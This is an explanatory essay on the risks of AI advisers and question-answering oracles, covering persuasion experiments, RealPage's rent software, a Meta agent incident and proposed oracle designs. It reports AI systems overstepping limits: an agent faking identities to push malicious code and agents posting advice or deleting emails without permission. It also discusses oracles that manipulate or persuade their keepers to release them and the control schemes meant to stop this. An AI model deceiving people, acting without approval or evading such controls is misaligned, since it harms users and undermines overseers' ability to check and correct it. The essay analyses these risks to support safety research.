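Participants in all three experiments had little to lose, because their choices were either imaginary or involved only a book or a few dollars. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that people are more cautious with money than with opinions. When the topic was policy, about 15% of those who talked to the model donated part of a bonus, compared with 12% of those who read cards, but this difference could be due to chance. About 39% to 40% of those who talked to the model signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards.

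The exception was investment, where around 61% of those who talked to the model staked part of a small bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Their final choice was not always the one the model had recommended, so the result measures confidence in that choice more than willingness to follow the model's advice.

A company choosing a million-dollar supplier will probably check an adviser's claims more carefully than a reader choosing a novel would. The experiments are better evidence about routine recommendations that people have little reason to question, which make up most of the IT assistant's 2,000 recommendations a month.

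Two of the experiments also restricted participants' access to other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window. A technician who checks the manufacturer's website or asks a colleague is harder to steer. Participants who are paid a fixed fee for a short task also have less reason to look for flaws than someone who must live with the result.

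Each experiment covered a single session. Over months of use, people might grow suspicious of an adviser that keeps recommending the same supplier, or they might come to trust it because most of its advice is good. The adviser's owner could encourage that trust by steering only a few valuable decisions and keeping the rest of the advice honest. None of these experiments tested that strategy.

The researchers also gave every steering model its aim, so their results measure how well an adviser can steer people when told to. They don't show how many real advisers have hidden aims or how often a model would start steering people on its own. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent created fake identities without being told to deceive anyone, and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. A human reviewer caught the code and refused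 to approve it.

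## How does advice cause damage at scale?

A reviewer who catches one piece of bad advice prevents one loss. When thousands of recipients rely on the same adviser, they can all receive bad advice at the same time. This can replace frequent small failures with a rare disaster, even if the expected harm is the same. A slight bias in the advice can also add up across recipients to a large effect that none of them would notice.

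### Ten thousand decisions with one adviser

Suppose an adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and recipients carry out all of them. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one case doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, about 100 decisions will fail, with a standard deviation of about 10 (√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). A company with enough staff to repair 120 failures will rarely run short.

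Now suppose all 10,000 recommendations depend on one fact, such as whether a new update is safe to install, and the adviser has a 1% chance of getting that fact wrong. The average is still 100 failures, but the company has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 10,000.

Most advisers probably fall between these extremes, because people ask them the same questions repeatedly. The middle row of the table assumes 100 questions, each asked 100 times and always answered the same way.

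| How the errors are related | Average failures | What the company sees | Chance of more than 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | Nearly always between 70 and 130 | Practically none |
| 100 questions, each asked 100 times | 100 | Usually 0, 100 or 200 | About 8% |
| One fact behind every answer | 100 | Nearly always none, but occasionally 10,000 | 1% |

If recipients refuse half of the bad advice, the average in every row falls to 50, but the rare disaster in the last row still causes about 5,000 failures. A company that can repair only 200 failures at a time would need its recipients to refuse 98% of the bad advice.

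That calculation also assumes recipients decide independently. If they all had the same training, or all use a setting that accepts recommendations automatically, they will tend to accept or refuse together, which moves the outcome back towards all or nothing.

### A tilt that shows only in totals

An adviser can also do damage at scale without making any recommendation that looks wrong. Suppose two brands of laptop are equally good, and an IT assistant should recommend each half the time. Its owner biases it to recommend brand A 52% of the time. No single recommendation is a mistake, since either laptop would do.

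A company that buys 100 laptops on this advice would expect 52 of brand A instead of 50. Chance alone moves that number by about 5 either way, so the company could not detect the tilt from its own purchases. Across 10,000 purchases, brand A would get about 5,200 instead of 5,000, and chance moves that total by only about 50. Chance alone would produce an excess of 200 or more about once in 30,000 times. At $1,000 a laptop, the tilt would give brand A an extra $200,000 in sales.

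If buyers follow the advice only half the time and otherwise choose evenly, brand A's share falls to 51%. That halves the gain, but an investigator would then need four times as many purchases to detect the tilt with the same confidence. The e-book experiment, which divided 2,012 people among five groups, would probably have missed even a two-point tilt. Detecting a tilt this small requires records from many customers, and the adviser's owner may be the only party that has them.

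### Rents from a shared model

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the company as the country's largest provider of such software for ordinary apartment buildings. The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case.

According to the department's amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, calculated a new price every night for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building). They used private data from competing landlords to estimate how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible price. The data included signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

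Competing landlords normally have to guess at one another's plans, and one who raises rents too far loses tenants to the building next door. The department argued that landlords gave up part of this competition when they shared private data through RealPage and agreed to use its software as designed. Their prices then came from a common model with some upward bias built in. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a price below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could go above the matching ceiling.

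The software also made prices more alike by borrowing data from other buildings when a building had too little history of its own. Two buildings that borrowed from similar sets would get similar recommendations. One of the country's largest landlords used borrowed data at more than 80% of its properties.

None of this required the software to make a mistake. For a landlord, a recommendation that raised revenue was good advice. Renters bore the cost, but they never saw the recommendation and could not refuse it. Leaving the decision to a person protects others only if that person has a reason to care about the harm, and here the landlord stood to gain from it.

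The effect on a city depends on how many landlords share the adviser. A 2022 ProPublica investigation found a Seattle neighbourhood where ten property managers ran 70% of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software. An industry figure quoted by The Real Deal (2023) replied that this was ordinary, since few local industries have more than ten companies sharing 70% of the market. That is a fair answer to the charge that too few firms control the market, but it does not address the shared adviser, which can make ten competitors behave more like one.

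It is less clear how much the software raised rents. At one building in that neighbourhood that used YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, compared with 33% at similar buildings downtown, but one building is weak evidence. In a statement to Inman (2022), RealPage blamed rising housing costs on a shortage of homes, which may well explain much of the increase. However, The Real Deal (2022) reports that the company had earlier taken credit at a conference for the software's role in driving rents up by 14.5%.

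### Free to refuse

The obvious defence of such software is that landlords were free to refuse its suggestions. Even according to the complaint, property managers could choose each morning to accept the recommended price, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different price.

Landlords often refused RealPage's recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. Former employees had told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of recommendations, but they may have been using a looser definition or thinking of particular clients.

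The wider bands are hard to interpret. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 and the software recommends $1,530. A manager who rejects the increase is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. But if the software recommends $1,560 and the manager charges $1,530, RealPage's definition counts that as a refusal, even though the rent rose by $30. Across 10,000 apartments, refusals of that kind would cost renters $300,000 a month. Neither measure shows what the landlord would have charged without the software.

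The software would still have influenced rents even if a manager had refused every recommendation. After the manager set a price for a floor plan, the software used it to calculate a price for each apartment and lease length, again drawing on competitors' data.

The complaint also describes how RealPage made recommendations harder to refuse than to accept. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, each with a written business reason. Preferring a different price did not count as a reason. The refusal then went to a RealPage pricing advisor or, at some companies, to an in-house specialist certified by RealPage. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's superior. One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

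Landlords could also turn on a setting that accepted price changes automatically, by default up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Within those limits, the software set prices as well as recommending them. RealPage trained its advisors to persuade reluctant clients to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, which accepted no changes, because the advisors would then only have to get them to raise the limit.

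RealPage settled before a trial could test these allegations. If they are accurate, the landlords' formal right to refuse recommendations is little evidence that they decided independently. The acceptance rate of 40% to 50% shows that many managers used that right, so the case is weaker evidence of blind deference than the 90% figure suggested. It better supports the conclusion that advice can influence a market even when recipients reject half of it.

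### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced their settlement in November 2025. It carried no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by any party. WSOC-TV reports that a North Carolina judge has since approved it.

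Several of the terms restrict the data the software can use. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to generate a price, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Competing buildings with different owners can't borrow the same data.

Other terms deal with the landlord's freedom to reject a recommended price. RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or obstruct a landlord who wants to override a price. Each landlord must choose its own limits for automatic acceptance, and the software must let prices fall below the floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above the ceiling. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

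Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, called the settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Hepner told Common Dreams. The settlement removes most of the shared private data. Whether or not Hepner is right about the law, landlords who use the same model on the same public data may still get similar recommendations.

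The federal settlement did not end the litigation. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to let their own case continue. Starting in late 2022, renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in those cases in October 2026.

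### One answer on a Meta forum

One bad recommendation can also affect many people if the recipient has enough power. In early 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view.

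The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the company gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

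Meta's spokesperson said that the agent, which headlines called "rogue", "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The spokesperson added that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or checking further. A footer on the post identified its author as a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this.

Meta is right that an employee changed the settings, but in saying so it also concedes how little the human step protected the company. The employee had a technical role and knew the advice came from an AI, but followed it anyway. In the only other case at Meta that The Verge mentions, a month earlier, an agent with the power to act deleted emails from one employee's inbox without permission. The agent that only gave advice caused a problem that reached far beyond one inbox, because the person who followed its advice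 had wider permissions than it did.

The agent was not strictly read-only, since posting on a forum is a write. If it had given its answer only to the engineer who asked, that engineer might have spotted the mistake before anyone acted on it. Instead, it posted the answer without approval, so the engineer had no chance to check it first and more people saw it. The damage still clearly depended on a person's decision to act on the advice, and a company could easily have let an adviser post answers without thinking of this as dangerous.

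### Handing decisions to a chatbot

RealPage and Meta are individual cases, chosen because something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people hand their judgement to an AI in ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

One AI model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, covering the user's beliefs, moral judgements and actions. The ratings describe what a conversation could do to a user, because the researchers could seldom see what the user did next.

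The table shows what counted as severe on each scale. The last column applies each rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration.

| Scale | What counted as severe | How often | Cases a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or provides invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Moral judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
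| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

Milder forms of handing over decisions were far more common. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 113 reaches the moderate level, at which users regularly delegate significant but isolated decisions. At 100 million conversations a day, that is nearly 900,000. In about 1 conversation in 47, users asked for direction on minor matters, such as whether to send a message now, but kept control of the decision.

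Many of the decisions were personal. Users asked for complete messages to partners and relatives and appeared to send them word for word. Some came back with regrets, including one summarised as "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since someone who sends a message and regrets it may never tell the chatbot.

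The AI could also have rated too many conversations as severe. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a low rate of false alarms would inflate their number. If the AI wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe on beliefs, those errors would account for about two-thirds of all the severe cases it found. The daily totals also assume that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect. The totals count conversations rather than people, so one person who returns every day is counted many times.

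Even so, the results are a real example of a pattern that shows only in totals. Claude most often risked distorting someone's beliefs by agreeing too readily. A reader of one such conversation might see only a supportive reply, but an assistant that leans towards agreement does so with everyone who uses it. The rate of moderate and severe cases also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. The cause is unknown but could be a change in who left ratings.

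The study's findings are less worrying for a workplace adviser like the IT assistant. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. However, the scales measure lost autonomy, so they would not register a technician deliberately following a wrong instruction, as the employee at Meta did.

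### How far recipients, institutions and rivals limit the damage

Differences between recipients reduce correlated error. Some Meta engineers would have tested the advice first, and by RealPage's own measure, fewer than half of its recommendations were accepted. But differences help only if they affect whether someone notices the mistake. A thousand technicians with different personalities may all lack the fact that would expose a bad update. Differences can also concentrate harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, risky conversations were more common among users in distress or dependent on the AI, so the people most exposed to bad advice were often those least able to reject it.

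Institutions can limit how long damage lasts. Meta closed the gap in under two hours, presumably because large companies watch for exposed data. RealPage's clients also had checks, but these encouraged managers to accept recommendations, because they had to justify only refusals to an advisor. In at least 683 zip codes, the same RealPage advisor was responsible for properties managed by different landlords, so some landlords even shared a human reviewer.

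Outside checks were slow. The complaint's acceptance figures begin in January 2017, renters first sued in late 2022, and the federal settlement came three years after that. Skewed prices are much harder to discover than an exposed database. A forecast of rising rents can also seem accurate because rents rise once enough landlords follow it.

People can also punish an adviser for bad advice by switching to another, but only if the advice harms them and they realise it. Landlords who earned more had no reason to leave RealPage, and those who used its advisory service agreed to quote rents only through its software. The Justice Department also alleged that rival products could not compete on their merits because RealPage had collected so much private data.

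Claude's users gave conversations rated moderate or severe more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted and regretted it, so some of those users might well have switched products. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it remained satisfied. Switching may also help little, because two assistants with different names can run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

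## Would a far more capable AI be safe if it could only answer questions?

Today's models can steer people's choices when told to, but people who check the facts can often catch them. The debate about oracles, AIs that only answer questions, concerns systems that know far more than anyone who questions them, so checking may no longer work. Much of the debate predates today's language models. Participants had no oracle this capable to test, so they argued from what its aims and abilities would imply.

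### An AI in a box

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI, they cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI that is free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why an oracle might still be dangerous. Even a confined oracle can influence the people who read its answers. It could offer them a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off.

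The companion paper supports this with an informal experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk five volunteers into releasing it, although each would receive $10 for refusing. Three of them released it. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how guards at a real laboratory would behave, but a far more capable AI might also be more persuasive than a person.

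The paper still describes oracles as "strictly safer" than AIs that can act, partly because an oracle with no machinery cannot build a means of escape. A safe oracle is also easier to define. Political and religious groups would disagree about what a safe independent AI should do, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

The paper also recommends choosing some of the oracle's answers at random, after it has given them, and testing those thoroughly. This works well against frequent errors. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%. But an oracle that gave one disastrous answer in every 100,000 would pass the same test 99% of the time. The test also works only for questions that people could eventually answer themselves, which aren't the ones they most need an oracle for.

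### A tool that wants nothing

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that a highly capable AI need not have goals that people must contain. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces the argument, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but gains nothing if the driver takes it.

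Karnofsky called such a system a tool. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains its calculation, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases, and a person can reject the first. The choice is easy only because the description of the bad plan makes clear what is wrong with it.

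In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objects that people often couldn't check a plan even if they saw all of it. When a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a search through billions of possible continuations. An oracle might similarly recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and its users would have to trust that it works. A laboratory could make and test the protein, but a short trial would miss a harmful effect that took ten years to appear.

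Asking for understandable plans does not solve the problem, because designers must still specify what makes an explanation good. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the designers instead reward good outcomes, the system may tell the patient a useful lie. Yudkowsky argues only that someone must still turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a working program, and does not claim that either failure is certain.

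Both failures require a system that chooses its words for their effect on the user, which Google Maps does not do. The main question is therefore whether designers can build a system that explains things well without training it on how people respond. Companies now train assistants partly on people's approval, so in this respect the assistants are closer to the system Yudkowsky worries about than to Karnofsky's example of Google Maps.

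An explanation also gives more protection when the question has an answer that is easy to check. A school timetable may take a long time to work out, but anyone can check it for clashes in minutes. Checking a 20-year economic plan may be nearly as hard as making one.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) propose a way to study advice that its recipient cannot fully check. A chess player receives suggestions from a much stronger program whose goal is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which goal the program has. A hostile program has to suggest moves that look good but fail later, while a friendly one may have to avoid its best moves because they look strange.

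Miller and colleagues propose measuring how likely the program must be to be friendly before the player does better by listening to it. A threshold of 40%, below which the player would ignore all advice, would be a worse result for oracles than a threshold of 20%. Their paper reports no games. Chess would also be an easy test in one respect, because a player finds out within hours whether the advice was good.

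### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if an AI that only answers questions were safe, it might not stay limited to answering them. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will give tools the power to act because agents are more useful. For example, someone who asks for directions would often prefer a car that drives them there. Waiting for a human also slows a system down. If human review accounts for half the time each trade takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the trading system's speed.

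Human oversight can also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess competitions in which people improved on a program's play by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. An organisation in that position would have little reason to keep the human, except to guard against a rare disaster.

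Gwern's second argument is that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by answering questions and doing nothing else. But a read-only agent can already choose which document to read next, and so become better informed, without permission to send payments. The argument for allowing more than read access is stronger for experiments, where the system may have to change something to learn from the result.

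Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, but leading companies have since concentrated on agents. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that most software acts without asking for approval. A car's stability control, for example, brakes without waiting for the driver to agree.

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, replied that competition is a reason to stop at oracles. He assumed that researchers had already learned to build honest oracles that did not manipulate people. Even then, he argued, someone would always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe design, so society would eventually have to agree on a limit. He thought oracles were a good limit because they could still help people develop technology and make better decisions.

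A rule that an AI may only "output pixels onto a screen" would also be easier for inspectors to verify than a rule about how cautious an agent must be. An employee could make a cautious agent reckless by removing its restraints, but turning an oracle into a reckless agent might take more technical work. If the oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one. Byrnes added, reluctantly, that the arrangement might only have to last until the oracle's help made current thinking about AI obsolete.

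The screen rule is weak because it covers only the oracle. A company could obey it and still connect a second program that reads the screen and carries out each recommendation, much like the earlier script that locked accounts. One commenter similarly objected that a human who is formally in charge may make little difference in practice. Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected the author's thinking. The case for a rule that inspectors can verify is still useful, but the rule would also have to cover what happens to the answers.

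### What yes and no can do

Designers might try to make an oracle harmless by limiting it to yes-or-no answers. It could no longer write a moving speech or hide a flaw in a blueprint. But each answer can still lead people to a different next step, so *k* answers can select among up to 2^*k* paths. Ten answers can select among up to 1,024 paths, and 20 among more than a million.

Suppose a drug company asks an oracle whether to test a compound. If the oracle says yes, the company asks whether to include children in the trial. If it says no, the company asks whether to close the laboratory. An oracle that foresaw all four possible futures could choose its two answers to bring about the one it preferred, without writing anything persuasive.

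This argument assumes that the oracle has an aim beyond the current question. An oracle that aims only to answer this question correctly gains nothing by distorting its answer to influence the next one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which would prevent some long-term plans. The paper also warns that an oracle restricted to a few possible answers could still steer events.

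The oracle must also predict how people will react, including what they will ask next. If it predicts each reaction correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 12% chance of predicting 20 reactions in a row. But it could adjust after each wrong prediction, so it would not need a perfect forecast at the start. Today's models may lack this foresight, but more capable models would probably have more of it.

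Finally, the oracle needs questions on which it can choose its answer freely. If people will check its answers to 15 of 20 questions, it can choose only the other five answers without risking their trust, which leaves 32 paths instead of about a million. Even those 32 may all lead to similar outcomes, or none may achieve the oracle's aim, so 2^*k* is an upper limit on its influence.

A dangerous user could also get around the format without the oracle's cooperation by asking for a harmful program one binary digit at a time, beginning with "Is the first digit 1?" A program of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 questions, which a short script could send automatically. Limiting each answer therefore gives little protection unless the number of questions is also limited.

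### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

An oracle can change events even if it has no aim and every answer is accurate. Suppose a sound bank would fail if most of its customers withdrew their money at once. When a trusted oracle publishes a 90% chance of such a run, customers hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails in nine out of ten such cases. A forecast of 5% would also have been accurate, because customers would have stayed calm and a run would have followed in only one case in 20.

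Let *f*(*p*) be the true chance of a run after the oracle publishes a forecast of *p*. The forecast is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*. In this example, *f*(0.05) = 0.05 and *f*(0.9) = 0.9, so requiring accuracy does not determine which of the two forecasts the oracle should publish. The choice could depend on an accident of training, or on a hidden aim that checking the oracle's accuracy would not reveal.

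The scoring method can determine which forecast the system chooses, but that won't necessarily be the better one for the bank. A common method counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and an accurate forecast of *p* has an average score of *p*(1 − *p*). The 5% forecast averages 0.0475 and the 90% forecast averages 0.09, so a system that minimised this score would choose the harmless 5% forecast.

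Suppose customers panic more readily, so that a forecast of 99% makes a run 99% likely. That forecast's average score is 0.0099, better than the harmless one's. Predictable outcomes get better scores, and a bank that is almost sure to fail is more predictable than one that will probably survive. Gwern describes a similar worry from Nick Bostrom, that an oracle might change the world to make questions about it easier to answer.

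The problem arises only when the forecast affects the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but a forecast about voters, investors or landlords can change what they do. An oracle's influence would grow with its reputation, because customers would be more likely to act on a warning from a system that had always been right.

### Rewarding only unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to work even for an extremely intelligent oracle. The paper assumes that the oracle tries to maximise its reward, that escaping would bring it the most reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

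In the first design, the counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do read it, but only after they have shut the oracle down with no reward. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic judge waits to see what happens, then rewards the oracle according to the rule:

**R = I_E × S(F, o)**

Here, *I_E* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the highest average score by giving its honest expectation. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If the true value is 6, an answer of 6 scores 0 and an answer of 8 scores −4.

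The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by answering as if nobody would see the answer. If asked about the bank, it would give the chance of a run if no forecast were published, so it could not choose between two self-fulfilling numbers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw a forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, so the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The table applies this rule to a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast.

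| Public forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Not applicable |
| 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5, the only forecast that would come true | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 | 0 |

With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. The main drawback of the design is that readers learn what would have happened if they had not read the answer, which is less useful the more they react to it. An investor who relied on the forecast of 6 would have underestimated the company's profit by almost a quarter.

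The oracle also learns only from erasures. If one question in 100 led to an erasure, 1,000 lessons would require 100,000 questions. After an erasure, people have to manage without the answer. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on a world where people had read the second one's answer.

The judge needs a measurable outcome too. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must run the trial even when nobody has read the oracle's answer. The judge must also be impossible to manipulate.

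The design depends most on the assumption that the oracle pursues only its reward. If training also gave it a preference for one company's success, a reward of zero would not stop it from promoting that company in the answers people do read.

### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, the AI can only choose from a list of answers that people have drawn up and consider safe. Escaping may still serve the AI's goals, but no answer on the list would let it escape.

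Suppose investors want to know which share will perform best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward:

**R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)**

|*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r*(*o*) is the chosen share's final rank. With five companies, picking the best performer earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Picking the third earns 0.5, and picking the worst earns nothing.

Here people read the answer before the outcome is known, so the prediction can fulfil itself. If investors buy whichever share the oracle names, its price may rise for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whichever answer is announced.

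Some questions have no obvious outcome to score. If a foundation asks which research project to fund, it will never learn how the rejected projects would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. The foundation gets a fair comparison but has to pay for two projects.

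The larger drawback is that the oracle can communicate very little. Choosing from a list of 32 answers conveys five bits of information, while a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten. People could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

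The same danger arises with a single oracle if its reward depends on several answers, because it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together cause harm. Its reward must therefore depend only on the next answer.

A list limits each answer whatever the oracle's aim, so this design depends less on successful training than the counterfactual one does. It relies instead on people to judge whether the list is safe. A list of 32 chemical compounds would be unsafe if one were toxic in a way that only the oracle understood.

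### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs are meant to make it safe to use a system that would escape if it could. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, instead wants to train a system that has no stake in what happens. *The Scientist AI*, a white paper from LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Read-only access limits the means to act, and Bengio's design would also limit the system's goals while allowing its intelligence to grow.

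Bengio, Cohen and colleagues introduced the design as "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. They want it to assist human scientists, check the actions of other AI agents and help people build smarter AI more safely. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist or had no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle's answers, these would be limited because they would describe a world other than the user's own.

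LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). A Chinese-language press release on PR Newswire later announced that Canada and Germany had promised it up to $300 million.

In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for the safety of the design's central component, the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

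The first stage separates facts from what people say. If a brochure calls a drug safe, the training data records this only as the manufacturer's claim, with the source and date. The Predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to make it treat people's goals and sales talk as things to explain, so that it doesn't learn to imitate them.

The next requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the Predictor's score never depends on what happens after someone uses its answer. The Predictor improves only by explaining a fixed set of data. It can learn that a frightening forecast would cause a bank run, but causing one would not improve its score. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which learn to please their users and so, in effect, to choose answers for their results.

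In the last stage, separate software checks each answer before releasing it. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it doesn't. It then converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't. If giving the answer raises the log-odds by more than a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

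In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 5% if the system stays silent and 90% if it publishes the higher forecast. Publishing that forecast raises the log-odds from −2.9 to 2.2, an increase of 5.1, so a system with a limit of 1 would withhold it. The system could publish the 5% forecast, which doesn't raise the chance of a run. This is an advantage over judging forecasts by accuracy alone, but silence may also alarm customers once they know why the system withholds answers.

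### What the proof leaves open

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For a harmful plan to pass the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training would favour them.

In a simplified case, a harmful plan would succeed only if the Predictor made 20 particular underestimates, each with a one in ten chance. The argument is appealing because, if these were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. Its main weakness is that a single false belief could cause them all, which would make the chance one in ten. The proof by Bengio and colleagues excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it does not cover a false belief that arises this way.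 It also measures safety against what the Predictor could infer from its data, and that data may not reveal every danger.

The proof holds only if nobody has selected the data to mislead the Predictor. Separating facts from claims should help against a dishonest brochure, because the data records who made the claim. A forged measurement is more dangerous, because the design treats direct measurements as facts. Bengio and colleagues set out what this separation must achieve, but someone still has to build a method that does it for an enormous body of text.

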